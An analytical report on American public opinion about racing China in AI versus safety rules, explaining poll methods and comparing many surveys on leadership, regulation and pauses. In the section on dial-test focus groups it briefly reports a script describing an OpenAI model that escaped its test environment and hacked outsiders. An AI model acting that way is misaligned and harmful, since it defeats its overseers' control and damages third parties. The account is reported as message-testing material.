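# Public opinion in the United States and China on racing versus AI safety

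## The question and how opinion is measured

Officials and company leaders in the United States often argue that the country must develop artificial intelligence (AI) quickly because China will do so anyway. In September 2026, Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that there could be no moratorium on AI development "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026). Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* lists President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks among those who argue that regulation would make the United States lose its lead. They are at least partly defending racing, which means developing AI as fast as possible to be ahead of a rival country and accepting less caution in exchange.

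Johnson appealed to the security of "every American family", and elected politicians generally claim to act for their voters. Surveys can investigate whether those voters want a race, but that involves three separate questions. Do people want their country to lead in AI? Would they accept less safety to lead? Does government policy follow their wishes?

A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. Someone may hope that the United States leads in AI and still oppose dropping a single safety test to achieve it. A large majority may oppose that trade while the government races anyway, because officials fear a military threat, companies lobby, or voters choose their representatives on other grounds. Even where the public and the government agree, public opinion may not have influenced the decision. Polls can measure whether people want their country to lead and what they would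 give up for it. Whether policy follows is a question of responsiveness, the extent to which government policy moves when public opinion moves. Judging it requires a record of what governments did as well as polls.

Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) characterises the American approach to AI as market-led and the Chinese one as state-led, with technological progress under central political control. By mid-September 2026, Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, had called on developers of frontier AI (the most capable models at a given time) to slow down for the sake of safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced similar views, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted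 to keep it there, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). Fear of catastrophic risks had by then put AI at the top of the agenda for Trump's meeting with President Xi Jinping that month, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The Chinese experts Chen interviewed objected to the idea of the race having a winner, since a winner would face the same risks as everyone else. Their opinions are poor evidence of what Chinese citizens think, because a state newspaper chose to print them.

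### Samples and weighting

A poll uses the answers of one or two thousand people to estimate the views of millions. How much one can trust the estimate depends first on how the respondents came to be in the sample.

In a probability sample, the pollster draws people at random from a list that covers nearly the whole population. The AP-NORC Center, a joint venture of the Associated Press news agency and the research institute NORC at the University of Chicago, uses this method. According to AP-NORC's *Survey Methodology* (2026), written for a July poll, NORC draws at random from a list of about 97% of American households and contacts those selected by post, email, telephone or in person. Those who agree join a standing panel called AmeriSpeak, and NORC draws a new random sample from the panel for each poll.

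About 24.9% of the households that NORC approached had joined the panel, and 29.7% of the members invited to the July poll completed it. Multiplying the two rates gives a cumulative response rate of 7.4%. People are invited at random but choose whether to take part, so the sample will be skewed if those who accept differ from those who decline. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) found that all three of the probability-based panels it examined overstated turnout in the 2020 presidential election by 8 or 9 percentage points. Voters are apparently more likely than nonvoters to answer surveys, which could affect the results of polls about politics.

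An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take online surveys, often after seeing an advertisement offering a reward. Pollsters like these panels because they are quick and cheap. In the same study, Pew Research Center compared three opt-in samples with the three probability-based panels on 28 topics with good government figures, such as employment, smoking and receipt of benefits. The average error was 2.6 percentage points for the probability-based panels and 5.8 for the opt-in samples. On average, the opt-in samples overstated the share of adults who received food stamps by 16 points.

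Some of that error comes from people who click through surveys for the money. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, included trap questions in a November 2024 survey of 11,114 opt-in respondents. Ten percent claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% failed at least one of four such questions. Bogus respondents also tend to answer "yes" whatever the question, and inattentive ones tend to pick answers near the top of the list. A question like "Do you support safety rules for AI?" therefore probably gains a few points of support from people who never read it. Asking people to choose between two policies avoids the automatic "yes", but the order of the policies then affects the answers, so careful pollsters vary it.

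Screening helps somewhat. In Mercer's test, the trap questions removed nearly all the automatic agreement. But matching respondents to official voter records made the problem worse, mainly because many honest people had declined to give their names and addresses.

Automated answers are a newer worry. In Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on the future of polling, Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew, says a fraudster with five automated accounts could hypothetically earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with about $22 from a panel that admits only people the pollster has chosen. The damage so far looks smaller than that incentive would suggest. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* covers a study that concluded "not yet", though two of its authors work for Prolific, a firm with a direct interest in that conclusion.

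Kennedy accepts that opt-in polls can still come close to probability-based polls in measuring all adults' opinions on a broad topic, and says the serious errors occur in results for young adults and for rare behaviours. An opt-in poll may therefore give a fair idea of whether Americans as a whole want AI regulation, but a poor idea of what Americans under 30 want.

Pollsters of both kinds correct their samples by weighting, which counts some respondents more than others. Suppose university graduates make up 50% of a sample but 40% of the population. Each graduate gets a weight of 40/50, or 0.8, and each non-graduate a weight of 60/50, or 1.2. AP-NORC weights by age, gender, region, race and ethnicity, education, and vote in the 2024 presidential election. The method works to the extent that the non-graduates who answered resemble those who did not. If people with strong feelings about AI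 are more willing to take a survey about it, adjusting for age or education will not remove the distortion.

### The margin of error

Even a perfectly random sample differs from the population by luck. The margin of error describes how large that luck is likely to be. At the usual 95% confidence level, about 95 of every 100 samples drawn in the same way would give a result within the margin of the true figure. For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and everyone answers, the formula is

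margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where *p* is the share who give a certain answer and *n* is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when *p* is one half, so pollsters normally publish the figure for that case.

For a late September 2026 poll about AI, AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults from the AmeriSpeak panel, as Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 2,140, the margin-of-error formula gives 2.1 percentage points, but the published margin is 2.9.

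Weighting and sample design account for the difference. A respondent with a weight of three stands in for three people, so whatever is accidental in that person's answer counts three times. A standard approximation of the resulting precision divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of the squared weights. If half of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 and the other half a weight of 1.5, the result is 1,000,000/1,250, so the poll is about as precise as one with 800 equally weighted respondents. Sample design has a similar effect, because a pollster may deliberately give some groups a higher chance of selection and must then weight them down.

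Statisticians express the total loss of precision as the design effect, which is the variance (the square of the typical chance error) divided by the variance of a simple random sample of the same size. For the September poll it is (2.9/2.1)², or about 1.9, so the 2,140 interviews were about as informative as 1,140 from a simple random sample. A design effect of this size is ordinary for a good poll. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which surveyed 1,320 adults about AI in the summer of 2026, published a design effect of 1.67 and a margin of 3.48 points, where the simple formula would give 2.7.

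Design effects can make a larger sample less precise than a smaller one. AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 2,596 adults in April and published a margin of error of 2.6 points. In June, AP-NORC (2026) interviewed 3,040 adults, and the margin was 2.8 points. The June sample included 544 people whom NORC had contacted again after a separate survey of Jewish youth, a small group that would have been overrepresented in the results at full weight.

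Smaller groups have wider margins of error. In AP-NORC's July poll, the margin was 3.7 points for all adults, 5.4 for Democrats and 6.0 for Republicans. The margin for the difference between the parties combines both of theirs, roughly √(5.4² + 6.0²), or 8 points, so a five-point gap between Democrats and Republicans in a poll of that size could easily be due to chance.

Strictly speaking, opt-in polls have no margin of sampling error, because nobody knows what chance each person had of entering the sample, according to *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the profession's main body in the United States. Many pollsters publish one anyway. *AI Toplines* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a think tank, gives a margin of 4.2% for 1,007 likely voters reached through web panels. Such a margin rests on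 the assumption that weighting has made the volunteers equivalent to a random sample. AAPOR also points out that the margin excludes errors caused by question wording in both opt-in and random-sample polls.

### Importance questions and trade-off questions

Wording matters a great deal when the subject is a race, because two reasonable questions can seem to yield opposite publics. Here is an invented pair:

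- "How important is it to you that the United States leads the world in AI?"
- "Should the United States require safety tests for new AI systems, even if China takes the lead, or skip the tests in order to stay ahead?"

The first is an importance question, which measures how much one goal matters to respondents without mentioning what they would give up for it. The second is a trade-off question, which makes respondents choose between two goods. A person can answer "very important" to the first and "require the tests" to the second without contradiction, so advocates of racing and of regulation could accurately quote different answers from the same person.

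In March 2025, Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* reported that 65% of American voters saw value in trying to keep the country's lead over China. In the same survey, 62% preferred strict rules to make AI safe and fair, even if the rules slowed innovation. If the firm asked everyone both questions, at least 27% of voters must have given both answers, since the two shares add up to 127%.

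Trade-off questions are the better evidence for the claim that the public wants a race, because racing by definition means giving something up. But the pollster decides what the trade-off is and asks respondents to take it as given. "Slower innovation" is a milder consequence than "China takes the lead", and many respondents may not believe that safety tests would cause either. Some may not believe that there is a lead to lose. According to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race*, 36% of American adults in June 2026 thought China was more advanced in AI, 12% thought the United States was, and a third were not sure. A question about "keeping" the lead makes little sense to someone who thinks China is ahead.

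Researchers can test how much the wording and surrounding arguments affect answers with a framing experiment, in which randomly chosen groups read different arguments before answering the same question.

### Comparing the two countries

Comparing one American poll with one Chinese poll on a similar subject does not reliably show how the two nations differ, because American polls alone vary widely. Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 43% of adults considered it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly under half gave the same ratings to competition with China as a government priority in AP-NORC's September poll. Change Research's figure for preserving the lead was 65%. All three polls concern the country's position in AI, but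 their results span more than 20 points because the pollsters used different wording and answer scales, interviewed adults in two cases and voters in the third, and did so up to 18 months apart. If a Chinese survey put support for national leadership in AI at 65%, the Chinese would appear keener on the race than Americans when compared with Pew's poll, but equally keen when compared with Change Research's.

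Surveys in the two countries also differ in ways that make their results harder to compare. Respondents in one country may take "leading" to mean keeping first place, while those in the other may take it to mean catching up. A sample of internet users leaves out different people in China than in the United States. Translation can make a question sound harsher or milder. The risk of criticising government policy to a stranger also differs between the two countries.

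Researchers can remove several of these obstacles by putting the same choices to people in both countries at the same time. Lundgren and Tallberg did this in December 2025 with a conjoint experiment in seven countries, including China and the United States. In a conjoint experiment, respondents choose between proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can measure the effect of each feature. People in different countries may still not answer the same questions equally honestly. Researchers can address this with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without any individual revealing it.

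## What Americans choose between speed, safety and a lead over China

Most Americans would like their country to lead in AI, and most would also accept slower development in return for safety rules. Pollsters have asked about both many times since early 2025, and the direction of the answers has hardly changed, but the percentages vary widely. Depending on the poll, between 43% and 79% of adults consider it important to be ahead, and between a fifth and nearly two thirds would stop the development of more powerful AI. Much of that spread comes from which answer scale pollsters use, what downsides they attach to each option, whether they mention a rival and whether they offer a middle option.

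### The importance of leading

Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay competitive in technology, surveyed American adults in 2025. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 79% called it important for the country to have more advanced AI technology than others. Pew Research Center's June 2026 figure for the importance of being the world's leader was 43%. The two questions were different, so the gap between the figures does not by itself show that American ambition nearly halved in a year.

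Pew's 43% and Gallup's 79% may both be right, because the two polls seem to have counted "important" differently. Pew offered five answers, and Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire* (2026) lists the share for each: 22% chose "extremely important", 21% "very", 34% "somewhat", 13% "not too" and 9% "not at all". The 43% combines the top two. Adding "somewhat important" raises it to 77%, two points below Gallup's result. Vigers and Lall give a single figure for "important" without dividing it by strength, so it presumably includes people who care only mildly. If so, nearly eight in ten Americans attach some importance to leading, and a little over four in ten attach a lot. The two questions also differed in wording, so the closeness of the match is probably partly coincidence.

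A survey by the research institute RAND can produce both figures, depending on which ratings count as important. In spring 2025, RAND asked 2,000 adults to rate the importance of American leadership in AI from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) lists the share who chose each rating. Of the respondents, 37% chose 10, and about 44% chose 9 or 10, which is close to Pew's figure. The share rises to 72% for ratings of 6 or higher, and to 85% if the midpoint of 5 is included.

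RAND concluded that the public resoundingly shares the Trump administration's view of AI as a competition that the country must win. The ratings don't support so strong a conclusion, because someone who rates leadership 10 out of 10 might rate safety 10 out of 10 as well.

After adjusting for sex, education and age, RAND found that respondents who considered themselves more familiar with AI gave American leadership higher ratings, but were no more or less worried about China becoming the leader. RAND infers that many Americans value a lead for the technology's benefits, while the worry about China comes from broader attitudes to that country. This is plausible, but people who call themselves familiar with AI may differ from others in ways RAND did not adjust for, such as occupation.

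In September 2026, AP-NORC asked US adults how important it was for the government to pursue each of six goals. Ortutay and Sanders report that about 8 in 10 considered keeping AI under human control extremely or very important, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Majorities also gave those answers for limiting environmental harm and growing the economy. About half did so for promoting innovation and slightly fewer for competing with China, which ranked last. The figure for competition is near Pew's 43%, which also came from a probability sample and used the same cut-off. Because respondents could call all six goals extremely important, the poll ranks the goals but doesn't show which ones people would sacrifice for others.

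### Six trade-off questions

Three polls made respondents weigh safety against speed without mentioning another country. Gallup asked such a question in its 2025 survey. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports on a Fox News poll from May 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) covers a national survey of adults released on September 30.

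Three other polls mentioned China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes an earlier Fox News poll, and *39% Say AI is Good for America* (Napolitan News Service, 2026) reports an online survey by the pollster Scott Rasmussen. The third is the April 2026 Change Research poll that Swartz analysed. The options below are paraphrased.

| Poll | For safety | For speed | Result | Source |
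|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025, adults | Keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even if that means fewer such rules | 80% to 9%, with 11% unsure | Vigers and Lall |
| Fox News, May 2026, 1,002 registered voters | Put protecting the public interest first | Put promoting innovation first | 80% to 19% | Balara |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026, adults | Support making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slows development | Oppose the requirement | 86% to 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
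| Fox News, December 2025, 1,001 registered voters | Develop AI carefully, to manage risks to the United States | Develop AI rapidly, to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% to 20% | Balara |
| Napolitan, March 2026, 1,000 registered voters | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% to 33%, with 23% not sure | Napolitan News Service |
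| Change Research, April 2026, 2,702 registered voters | Stricter rules, even if China may take the lead | No stricter rules | Majority for stricter rules | Swartz |

More people chose safety than speed in all six polls, and in five of them a majority chose safety. Between 9% and 33% chose speed, depending on the wording.

### What a cost changes

Almost all Americans support AI safety rules when the question mentions no tradeoff. In Gallup's survey, 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules, but only 80% would keep rules if they slowed development. More people were unsure (11%) than wanted the fastest development (9%). Support fell less in Quinnipiac's survey, where 91% of adults considered it very or somewhat important to establish guardrails for AI and 86% supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. In both surveys, the paired questions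 differ in more than the mention of slower development, so the drops of 17 and 5 points are only a rough measure of its effect.

The two pollsters also described the tradeoff differently. Gallup told respondents that rules would mean slower development and that fast development would mean fewer rules. Quinnipiac described one proposal and its drawback, then asked whether respondents supported or opposed it. Opponents had to reject safety standards without hearing what the country would gain by rejecting them. This probably explains some of the six-point difference in support, and it makes Gallup's question the fairer test.

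The phrase "rules for AI safety and data security" in Gallup's question could cover many different policies, and Vigers and Lall note that the poll did not explore which rules people had in mind. One respondent may have pictured a ban on selling customers' data and another a licence for training frontier AI, and both would be counted in the 80%. The question is also vague about what people would give up for these rules. Few would notice if the next AI model arrived six months late, but a loss of jobs or military strength might matter to them a great deal.

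Even so, the survey suggests that most people who want their country to lead also prefer rules to speed. Having the most advanced technology was important to 79% of adults, and 80% preferred rules to speed, so if all respondents answered both questions, at least 59% held both views. Only 9% chose the fastest possible development, which means at least 70% called a lead important without choosing speed. An advocate of racing who cites the 79% is therefore counting mostly people who did not choose speed when Gallup offered it.

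These answers are from 2025. Gallup and its partner surveyed 3,152 adults in June 2026, and Gallup's *SCSP American Priorities for AI* (2026) reports that Americans were using AI more, still had little trust in it, and were less optimistic about its effects on jobs, productivity and the economy. These findings don't suggest that support for speed has grown.

### What naming China changes

When a survey question asks people to choose between rules and "faster development", they have little reason to want speed. Mentioning China gives them a reason, because faster development then offers security or national pride, while caution risks defeat. Some people would probably switch to the faster option.

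The two Fox News polls show little sign that mentioning competition with China weakens support for caution. The same pair of firms, one Democratic and one Republican, ran both polls, drew both samples from a national voter file and interviewed people in the same ways. About 80% preferred caution to staying ahead of China in December, and 80% preferred protecting the public to innovation in May. If mentioning China strongly swayed people, the December figure should have been clearly lower.

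However, Fox changed the safe option as well as the fast one. "A careful approach" is hard to dislike, since it involves no particular rule and the December question did not tell voters that being careful would let China win. Change Research did attach that loss to the safe option, and a majority still preferred stricter rules. Its results are also weak evidence that the loss matters to some Republicans. In March 2025, when the stated downside of strict rules was that American companies would become less competitive globally, Swartz found majorities for the rules in every party. For April 2026, when the downside was that China might take the lead, Swartz reports only that more Republicans wanted regulation than opposed it.

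Napolitan News Service found by far the weakest support for safety, 43% to 33%, but its question differs from Fox's in several ways. Napolitan offered a "not sure" option, which 23% of voters chose, while Fox recorded almost no undecided voters. Among the Napolitan voters who picked a side, 57% chose safety (43 divided by 76). So if the unsure voters would have split the same way, the "not sure" option explains about 14 points of the 37-point gap between the two polls.

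Something else must account for the other 23 points. The Napolitan question used the phrase "strict government regulations", which sounds more burdensome than a careful approach, and stated explicitly that China might become the world leader. The poll also asked voters which course was riskier rather than which they preferred. Someone might consider Chinese leadership the greater danger but think it unlikely, and so still want the regulations. The poll cannot separate these effects, and naming China may account for only a small part of their combined size.

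A stronger prompt can shift opinion further. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, asked respondents the same question before and after they considered China becoming the world leader in AI. The share who wanted the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%, a large increase, but two thirds of respondents still did not choose that option.

### Slowing down or stopping

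More Americans want to slow AI development than to stop it. When Quinnipiac gave adults four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful AI systems until someone can evaluate their safety. The remaining 23% picked one of the other two options or gave no answer. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), from the same month, Salvanto and colleagues also conclude that Americans want to slow AI down but not stop it.

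Other polls found much more support for a stop. In a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults in September 2026, 48% agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify an outright pause, according to *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), an article on the technology news site Futurism. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two thirds of adults favoured an immediate pause until safety is proven.

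The clearest evidence on why these figures differ comes from the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), based on the June survey of likely voters. The institute asked voters to choose between three policies, two at a time. The first would ban AI systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. The second would require safety and security standards, including guardrails against bioweapons and loss of human control. The third would leave developers unregulated and hold users solely responsible for illegal acts.

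| Alternative to a stop | Support for a stop | Source |
|---|---|---|
| None: respondents judged a pause by itself | Just under two thirds | Future of Life Institute |
| No regulation | 63% | AI Policy Institute |
| Continue building powerful AI for its benefits | 48% | Landymore |
| Slow down, or one of two other options | 30% | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| Mandatory safety standards | 21% | AI Policy Institute |

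Voters preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but they preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%. The same voters answered both questions on the same days, so their opinion of the ban can hardly have changed.

The 21% who preferred a ban to standards presumably also preferred it to no regulation. That leaves 42% (63 minus 21) who chose the ban only when standards were not available. A ban was their second choice, but a poll that offers only the two extremes counts them as supporters of a ban. The share who were unsure also rose, from 13% when standards were the alternative to 20% when it was no regulation, perhaps because some voters could not find an option they liked.

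The institute found a smaller version of the same effect with data centers, which house the computers for AI. 57% of respondents chose a ban on local data centers when the alternative was data centers without AI rules. Support for an identically worded ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centers with guardrails, which 47% accepted.

Including a middle option in a survey question can also mislead. People who have not thought about a subject are often drawn to the moderate answer, and "mandatory standards" lets them avoid deciding how strict the standards should be. Standards that no current company could meet would amount to a ban. But governments can choose intermediate policies, so questions that include one describe the real decision better than those that don't.

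Some of the variation comes from how the polls describe the stop. The AI Policy Institute tested a ban that would end once research proved the systems safe, and the Future of Life Institute's pause had a similar condition. Both sound temporary and reasonable. An "outright pause", as Landymore describes the Politico question, sounds more drastic, which may be one reason it fell just short of a majority.

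Some Americans who fear AI do not support pausing it. In the Politico poll, about two thirds of adults saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity, while 48% favoured a pause. Some of these people may doubt that a pause would work or that rivals would observe it. Others may prefer a less severe measure.

Questions about regulation in general produce a narrower range of answers. The AI Policy Institute asked about federal oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59%, for testing the strongest models for national-security risks, and highest, at 78%, when the only alternative to mandatory standards was no regulation. When the alternative was a voluntary review, 65% wanted the government to require one and 22% did not. Changing the wording moved support by almost 20 points, but no version produced a majority against oversight.

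Results vary least on the simplest question, whether AI is moving too fast. In AP-NORC's September poll, 64% of adults said "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". YouGov (2026) found 65% for "too quickly" in a poll for The Economist at the end of May, and 63% in July. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports the same view among 6 in 10 registered voters. The results differ by only about five points, although AP-NORC used a probability panel, YouGov an opt-in panel and Fox a random sample of voters. For national totals on a question this broad, the wording seems to matter more than the source of the sample.

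### Who is ahead

Americans disagree about who leads in AI, and many say they do not know. In Pew's June survey, 36% considered China more advanced, 12% considered the United States more advanced, and 18% called the two about equal. In 2025, Gallup asked how the United States was doing compared with other countries, without naming any. Twelve percent thought it was moving ahead, 22% thought it was falling behind, 34% thought it was keeping pace and 32% were unsure.

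By contrast, in a poll by the London consultancy Public First, 51% of American respondents said the United States was leading the AI race, 24% said China was and 25% did not know, Futurism reports. Public First surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*.

Those three shares add up to 100%, so Public First apparently had no category for a tie. That cannot explain the disagreement with Pew, because Pew's figure would have risen only from 12% to 30% even if everyone who called the countries equal had chosen the United States. The word "leading" may have made people think of famous American companies in a way that "more advanced" did not, or the samples may have differed. A quarter to a third of respondents were unsure in each poll, so many of the other answers are probably guesses, which are easy to influence.

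Pew found that women were more likely than men to consider China more advanced (41% against 31%), and Democrats more likely than Republicans (43% against 30%), counting those who lean towards each party. But women and Democrats were less likely to consider American leadership very important. These group averages don't show how the two beliefs are related in individuals, but they offer no support for the idea that believing their country is behind makes people want to race.

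### Party, sex and age

Republicans and Democrats differ more about leading in AI than about safety. Fifty-four percent of Republicans and 34% of Democrats told Pew that American leadership in AI was extremely or very important, a gap of 20 points. When Gallup asked people to choose between rules and speed, 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans chose rules. In the Fox News poll of May 2026, 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first. Napolitan News Service found that slightly more Republicans (48%) than Democrats (42%) considered light regulation the bigger risk, though a six-point gap between subgroups of a 1,000-person poll could easily be due to chance.

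The gap between the parties is wider and less stable on the pace of AI. Labow reports that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans called it too fast in September. In YouGov's polls, the gap was 5 points at the end of May and 12 in July. The differences may come from the pollsters' methods and from small subgroups. Republicans may also have moved towards Trump's position after he spoke out against a slowdown, but three polls by two organisations are too few to establish that. Voters were also divided over a pause. In the Politico poll, 58% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 supported one, as did 44% of Trump voters, slightly more than the 40% of Trump voters who wanted to continue building.

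Wording affects the parties differently. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, Republicans were more supportive than Democrats of proposals about security. Limits on exporting AI software and hardware to adversaries had the support of 72% of Republicans and 61% of Democrats, and national-security testing had the support of 65% and 56%. Democrats were somewhat more supportive of government-led safety standards, by 67% to 61%. Pollsters can therefore influence how much the parties appear to agree by choosing which reason to give for a rule.

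Differences between men and women are more consistent. Half of men and 36% of women told Pew that leading in AI was extremely or very important, and RAND found the same tendency. Women were more inclined to caution in the December 2025 Fox News poll. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI.

Age is the hardest to interpret because the pattern reverses from one question to another. Pew Research Center found that 56% of Americans aged 65 and over considered leading extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30, 36% of whom called it not too or not at all important. Similarly, when Fox presented speed as a way to stay ahead of China, voters under 30 were more likely to choose caution and those over 65 were more likely to choose speed. But when Fox gave innovation as the reason for speed five months later, 88%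 of voters aged 65 and over put protecting the public first, compared with 66% of those under 30.

The most likely explanation is that the age groups respond to different reasons for speed: older voters are wary of AI but want to beat China, while younger voters care less about beating China and are more open to the technology. The AI Policy Institute's figures fit this description of younger voters. Among voters aged 18 to 34, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over, and only 50% of the younger group preferred required review of advanced models to a voluntary process. However, the survey used an opt-in panel, a type of sample that is least accurate for young adults.

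Even polls with better samples give conflicting results. AP-NORC found people under 30 more worried about the speed of development than people over 60, while the Fox News poll on pace found the opposite. Claims that young Americans as a group want AI to go faster, or slower, currently depend on which poll is used.

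## How firm the American answers are

Even an accurate poll may be a poor guide to what people will think once politicians start arguing about the issue. About 80% of Americans choose safety rules over faster AI development, but some of them may never have heard the case for speed, and others may have first considered the question during the survey. The preference for caution holds up in most available tests, but it weakens when people think about China winning. Very few voters count AI among the country's biggest problems.

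### The argument about China

The clearest randomised test of arguments about an AI race with China dates from June 2018, more than four years before the release of ChatGPT, when Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults. According to their paper, *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the polling firm YouGov drew a random sample of the population and then picked members of its online panel who resembled the people in it. Zhang and Dafoe registered nearly all of their analysis in advance, which kept them from trying many analyses and reporting only the striking ones.

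Their 2019 report, which includes GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describes the experiment. Everyone first read that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race was beginning and the United States and China were spending billions on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons and similar purposes. A comparison group read nothing more. Each of the other respondents read one of three short news articles:

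- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quotation from a senior National Security Council official.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Elon Musk.
- The arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quotation from Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

Respondents then rated two statements. One supported investing more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this might worsen the arms race. The other supported working hard to cooperate with China, even if the United States had to give up some of its advantages.

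On average, Americans weakly agreed with both the statement on military investment and the one on cooperation. The correlation between the two answers was −0.05, so a person's view of military investment hardly predicted their view of cooperation. The article about staying ahead of China did little to change either answer. Only the Musk article had a notable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27%.

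This is modest evidence that a call to beat China does not easily persuade people. The comparison group had also read about an arms race, so the experiment measured only what the articles added to that alarming introduction. The Musk result may be partly luck, because testing three articles on two statements makes six comparisons. If no article had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test would be about 26%. The Hawking article contained the same warning about war but did not have the same effect. The experiment also concerned military spending, which people may judge differently from safety rules.

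America's New Majority Project found a much larger shift with its before-and-after question, in a poll probably from 2023 or soon after. Once respondents had considered China becoming the world leader, support for limits on rapid AI development fell from 66% to 50%, while support for the fastest possible development rose from 19% to 33%. The lead for limits shrank from 47 points to 17.

Asking the same question before and after raising the threat of China cannot show how much of this change the threat caused. Some people who see a question twice will guess that the pollster is looking for a change of mind and change their answer. Others will stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The real effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the poll suggests.

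The project would have gotten a clearer answer if it had randomly divided 1,000 respondents into two groups and mentioned China to only one. The groups would have been similar on average in every other respect, and each person would have answered only once, so no earlier answer could have influenced them. Chance alone would rarely have produced a difference of more than about 6 points between the groups, so a real 14-point effect would have been easy to detect.

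Even if the whole shift was genuine, most respondents still did not favor racing after being reminded about China. In the same poll, 43% considered Chinese leadership in AI a greater risk to American safety than rapid development at home, but only 33% chose the fastest development. At least 10% of respondents therefore saw a Chinese lead as the greater risk but did not choose the fastest development.

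Americans who want to stay ahead of China may have ways other than faster development in mind. The AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* reports a January 2025 poll of 1,228 people that asked how to keep a lead over China. In that poll, 45% supported export controls and security requirements to slow China down, 25% preferred subsidies and lighter regulation to speed up American developers, and 30% were unsure.

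Newer randomised experiments have tested arguments related to the warning about a foreign rival, but not that warning itself. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Positive messages lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. So some arguments can weaken support for AI rules, but a warning about a foreign rival may work differently from a promise of environmental benefits.

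Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) covers focus groups held in July and August 2026, in which participants registered their reactions while listening to scripted messages. Conservatives worried more than liberals that China would get control of chips and use them against the United States. Some conservative men feared that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, but most of these men wanted a binding international agreement.

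The July script cited warnings from Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which conservatives did not find convincing. In August, Engagious replaced the warnings with an account of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked outsiders, and the script became much more persuasive. The firm also changed other parts of the script and did not assign people to versions at random, so the incident may not explain all of the improvement. Engagious was looking for messages that would build support for guardrails. Participants found its script for racing weak, and a skilled advocate might have written a more persuasive one.

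### Hearing both sides

The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland tries to give respondents a fair debate before they decide, and has experts from each side review the material. Its *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a survey of 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025. One proposal would require AI programs that affect decisions about matters such as loans, jobs and medical coverage to pass a safety test before general use. Respondents rated five arguments for the proposal and five against it, alternating between the two sides.

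Between 77% and 84% of respondents found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59% and 69% said the same of each argument against it. For the first pair of arguments, the shares were 83% and 60%, so at least 43% of respondents found both convincing. After reading the arguments, 79% favoured the proposal, including 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

Some of that support was weak. Before the final vote, respondents rated the proposal from 0 to 10, with 5 meaning "just tolerable", and only 70% rated it above 5. At least 9% therefore favoured a proposal they considered no better than tolerable. The survey had no group that voted without reading the arguments, so its results can't show whether reading them raised or lowered support.

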